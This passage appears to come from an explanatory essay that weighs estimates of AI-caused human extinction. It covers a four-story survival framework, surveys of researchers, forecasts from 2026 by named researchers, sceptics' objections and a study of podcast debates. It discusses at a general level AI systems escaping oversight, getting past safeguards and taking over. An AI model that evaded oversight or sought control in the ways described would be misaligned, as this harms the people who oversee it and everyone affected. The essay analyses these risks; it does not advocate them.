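- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying us.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any AI that wants to destroy us.

They use "destroy" to mean extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, or a loss of autonomy so complete that people can't make meaningful choices. They consider a period of a few thousand years, so each story has to stay true for that long.

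They doubt that scientific obstacles will last that long. AI as good as human researchers could help design better AI, and millions of merely human-level systems running factories and weapons might be dangerous enough. Some critics say that larger language models will never learn to plan, or that developers will run out of human text. Even if these critics are right, their claims are better evidence about the next few decades than about the next few thousand years.

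A ban would require governments to agree on the danger, give up the benefits and trust their rivals to do the same. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident might lead to one, but small accidents persuade few people and enormous ones are rare. The Hindenburg disaster ended airship development, whereas cars kill over a million people a year and remain legal. Good safety work could make a ban less likely. In one of their scenarios, engineers stop an AI from destroying a city in 2030, so nobody sees a need for a ban, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same safeguards and destroys humanity.

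They count an AI as aligned if it has no reason to destroy people, even if it doesn't care about them. An AI whose only goal was to study abstract mathematics might qualify. But they expect most AIs to compete with people for resources and control, and they point out that companies would not be satisfied with a harmless AI that ignored them. If it flew off into space, its makers would keep building new ones until one stayed and did useful work.

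Cappelen and colleagues object to oversight because small risks, such as errors in a safety proof's model of the world, add up. If AI had a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, we would have only a 5% chance of surviving 3,000 years. This assumes that the risk never falls. If it were 5% in the first century and halved every century after that, the total risk would level off at about 10%. They reply that safety techniques will sometimes lag behind new AI abilities, so the risk will keep rising again. That seems plausible, but how much it matters depends on how long and how dangerous those periods are.

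### Multiplying the chances

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chance that there is no technical plateau by the chance that there is then no ban, and so on for the other two stories. If each story has a 90% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If each has a 50% chance of failing, the chance of destruction is about 6%.

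The paper describes several imaginary people who disagree about how likely each story is to succeed. The last column of the table below multiplies only the chances that alignment and oversight fail, which gives the risk once extremely powerful AI exists.

| View | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction | Destruction if powerful AI exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
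| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% | 25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% | 30% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% | 72% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% | 81% |

The last column is closer to measuring whether we would survive a superintelligence with different goals. Its figures are too low for that because they include the chance that the AI's goals match ours. But they also count some futures in which people survive without autonomy as destruction, which raises them.

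The paper has two arithmetic slips. For someone who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance of success, it puts the chance of destruction between 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be 32% (0.75⁴). It also says the strong optimist thinks *survival* is 6,561 times more likely than the pessimist does, but that is the ratio between their estimates for destruction. Their estimates for survival, 99.99% and 34%, differ by a factor of about three.

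Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the chance of destruction is significant, "say at least 5%". Anyone who gives the two plateaus at most an 80% chance of saving us must give alignment and oversight together at least a 75% chance to get below 5%. They call this quite a strong attitude, but giving each a 50% chance is enough (1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). They also mention that there may be other survival stories. A fifth story with a 50% chance of success would cut the moderate optimist's chance of destruction from 6% to 3%. The method is useful for finding where two people disagree, but like Barrett and Baum's fault tree, it doesn't provide a way to choose the numbers.

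### When the failures share a cause

People who use this method often estimate each chance separately and forget that the failures may be connected. Suppose each of the four stories has a 50% chance of failing overall. Destruction requires all four to fail, so its chance is about 6% if the failures are independent and 50% if they always happen together.

A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or reckless, and each story has a 20% chance of failing in a careful world and an 80% chance in a reckless one. Each still fails half the time overall, but the chance that all four fail is about 21% (half of 0.8⁴ plus half of 0.2⁴). Once one story has failed, we probably live in the reckless world, so we should expect the next to fail too.

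The formula that Cappelen and colleagues use already allows for this, because each chance is conditional on the earlier failures. But those chances are hard to estimate. We have to judge how well oversight would work in a world that had failed to ban dangerous AI and then failed to align it, where people would probably be rushing to develop it. Failures can also make one another less likely. A frightening lapse in oversight might finally persuade governments to agree on a ban.

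### What AI researchers say in surveys

AI Impacts, a research project that received one of FLI's 2015 grants, has helped survey researchers who published at leading AI conferences. The 2016 survey had 352 respondents (a 21% response rate), the 2022 survey had 738 (about 17%), and the 2023 survey had 2,778 (about 15%). All three surveys asked respondents to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes. The median answer for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% each time.

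The 2023 survey also put three more direct questions to different groups of respondents:

| Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or such disempowerment | 10% | 19% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. The higher figures in the bottom row are odd, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause these outcomes. A specific event can't be more likely than a general one that includes it. Mentioning loss of control probably made people think of a danger they had otherwise overlooked or underrated.

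Wording had an even larger effect elsewhere in the same survey. The combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but put the date for every *occupation* at 2116. The two events are nearly the same, yet the forecasts are 69 years apart, so we should not read much into the difference between 5% and 10%.

These surveys show that many people who publish AI research are concerned, but few are nearly certain of doom. The surveys don't give a separate probability for extinction because their direct questions combine it with disempowerment. Also, about 85% of the people invited in 2023 didn't respond, and we don't know whether they were more or less worried than those who did.

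A 2022 forecasting tournament asked about extinction separately. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause it by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%.

### Estimates from autumn 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed that AI could kill all humans, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) quotes both posts. Hubinger's figure is a lower limit on the chance of literal extinction by about September 2036. He considers the risk from present models low but worries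 about what more capable ones might become.

Some news reports changed these claims. Maxwell opens by saying the danger exists "without proper safeguards", a condition Hubinger didn't state. The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026) changes Coxon's "by the end of the decade" to "within a decade", which adds about six years. It also calls the estimate "Anthropic's admission", although Hubinger gave it as a personal opinion.

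Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, gave a much higher figure. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He expects our actions over the next two to ten years to determine the outcome, but he doesn't say the deaths would happen in that time. He says the figure isn't precise. He uses it to convey that several basic disputes about AI remain open, and he doesn't expect anyone to settle them until it is too late to change course.

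Christiano's warnings are about losing control of AI and don't estimate the chance of extinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him in September as seeing "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. Forbes Australia reported that he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" in his Toronto lecture in November. If the chance of a takeover were 40%, and a quarter of takeovers led to extinction, as Greenblatt guesses, the chance of extinction would be 10%. Christiano and Hubinger may therefore disagree less than they seem to.

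These figures depend partly on how likely somebody is to build a superintelligence with different goals. To estimate humanity's chance of surviving one, we have to divide the chance of extinction by the chance that somebody builds such a machine, then subtract the result from 1. This assumes that AI could cause extinction in no other way. For example, if a person gives extinction a 10% chance and such a machine a 50% chance in the same period, they should give humanity about an 80% chance of surviving it (1 − 0.10/0.50). If they give the machine only a 12% chance, they should give humanity about a 17% chance. Two people who give the same chance of extinction can therefore hold opposite views about whether people would survive a misaligned superintelligence.

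### The sceptics' case

Many informed people think these fears are greatly exaggerated. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher at SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council. He says the arguments "don't really hold water" and calls them science fiction that helps AI companies recruit a certain type of person.

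The story also describes a report by the research organisation RAND on how AI might cause a catastrophe. RAND's researchers concluded that AI couldn't currently trigger the use of nuclear weapons because the systems that command them have strict safeguards. This could change, they added, if governments gave AI a role in decisions about using them or if AI gained unauthorised access. In their scenario for an engineered disease, people would still oversee and carry out the attack. These findings are good evidence against an imminent, fully automated apocalypse, but weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which might find people to help it or build machines to replace them.

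Sceptics also complain that nobody can explain exactly how AI would kill everyone. Coxon himself admitted it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". This should make us less confident, since a danger that nobody can describe in detail is hard to check. But a detailed account would be less likely to come true than the general prediction, because each added detail could turn out to be wrong.

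Others suspect the companies' motives. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that predictions of disaster attract press coverage and impress investors, and that the companies' environmental damage is the greater threat. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction by AI a story that the industry has imposed on everyone. Companies do benefit from seeming to have very powerful technology. But this motive fits Coxon badly, since he gave up his job, and it is an odd explanation for Hubinger's statement that his employer has no plan for aligning superintelligence.

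Guerrero-Saade's remark about recruitment suggests a better reason for doubt. If companies attract people who already find these scenarios convincing, many employees' belief in them is weaker evidence. Selection can also work the other way, because people who find the danger overwhelming may refuse to work there.

In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) is more worried that some people will use AI to oppress, hurt and kill others. That is a reasonable priority, especially for the next few years. It doesn't require a low estimate of extinction risk, since someone could think oppression very likely and still give extinction a 5% chance.

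Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, made a more detailed case in a podcast interview, which *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) summarizes. He expects AI to improve gradually, giving people time to correct mistakes, and breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting lead. He argues that an AI trying to manipulate you would have to get past your own AI assistant, which would be at least as clever and would work like a spam filter. He also thinks people will find countermeasures to AI, as they always have with new technologies.

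This is a serious argument, because a world with many equally capable and well-behaved AIs would be much harder to take over than a world with one dominant AI. But it depends on those assistants having the goals we want. If companies train them all by similar methods, they may share the same flaws, and an assistant with the wrong goals would be a poor defence against another. LeCun's appeal to history also works best for mistakes that people survive and can then learn to prevent.

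### Where the arguments part

Koçak and colleagues studied what underlies such disputes. They used language models to break down guests' reasoning about AI into premises across 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, which often features AI researchers. They classified the premises as present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions or values. The models also supplied unstated premises. Two people checked 200 of the resulting arguments and had no reservations about 196.

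The podcast contained 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues compared every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one from a different speaker to find the basic disagreements that led to the others. About 40% of these basic disagreements were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values, although facts made up 39% of the premises.

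The two sides mostly accept the same facts and want people to survive, but disagree about how AI works and what it will do. The most common pessimistic argument was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. Optimists often answered that nobody has a credible path to superintelligence in the near future, or that AI lacks dangerous drives because it is designed rather than evolved. An optimist who relies only on the lack of a near-term path could still expect a superintelligence to kill everyone if one were built.

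One comparison contrasts LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who likens permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Yampolskiy argues that such control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a hundred years or more, and that one failure could be the last. Koçak and colleagues say the two disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure.

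The two men's conclusions also differ in strength. Yampolskiy argues that nobody can *guarantee* permanent safety, while LeCun argues that the risks are *manageable*, and both could be right. They disagree more directly when Yampolskiy calls the problem of control effectively unsolvable.

One host chose the guests, so the study's percentages describe his podcast and not AI experts in general. Talkative guests who drew several conclusions also count more, because each appears in hundreds of comparisons. But Koçak and colleagues cite an earlier project with a similar finding. Experts from both sides discussed the risk for months, and the project traced their disagreement mainly to different forecasts and views about causes. Their positions hardly moved closer together, which suggests that better communication alone won't settle the disagreement.

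### What the numbers can support

Nobody can check forecasts of human extinction the way we check a weather forecaster's, by counting how often it rained on the days they gave a 70% chance of rain. Extinction has never happened, and if it did, nobody would be left to check the forecasts.

We wouldn't learn much from survival either. Suppose one person gives extinction a 10% chance over the next decade, another gives it 0.1%, and we think each is equally likely to be right. If people are still here in ten years, we should think the more optimistic person is about 53% likely to be right (0.999 ÷ (0.999 + 0.9)), up from 50%.

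Checking predictions about earlier developments can help us assess these forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035. AI reached that standard in 2025. The superforecasters' low estimates of extinction may therefore partly reflect an expectation of slow progress. But they could be wrong about the speed of progress and still be right about what capable AI will do. Evidence on whether models behave badly less often as they improve, or whether people can recover from increasingly large failures, would bear more directly on the two sides' disagreement.

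An estimate such as Irving's 50% is therefore different from the 50% chance that a coin will land heads. We know so much about coins that another toss won't change our minds, whereas Irving's figure summarises unresolved arguments, and one good discovery about alignment could reasonably move it a long way. It would also be a mistake to treat the average of everyone's estimates as a measurement, because many rest on the same few arguments. Estimates built from several guesses, as Miller's were, are no more reliable than the guesses.

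People can still use the numbers to decide what to do. The mathematician Timothy Gowers is too uncertain to defend any particular figure, but in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) he explains why he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. If mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average. People can find that worthwhile without deciding whether the risk is 5% or 50%.

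It is harder to know whether a given project would achieve even that. A reduction of 0.1 points is too small to observe, and some work meant to make AI safer might speed up its development or make people overconfident. Because there are no past cases, the benefit of a remedy is as hard to measure as the danger.
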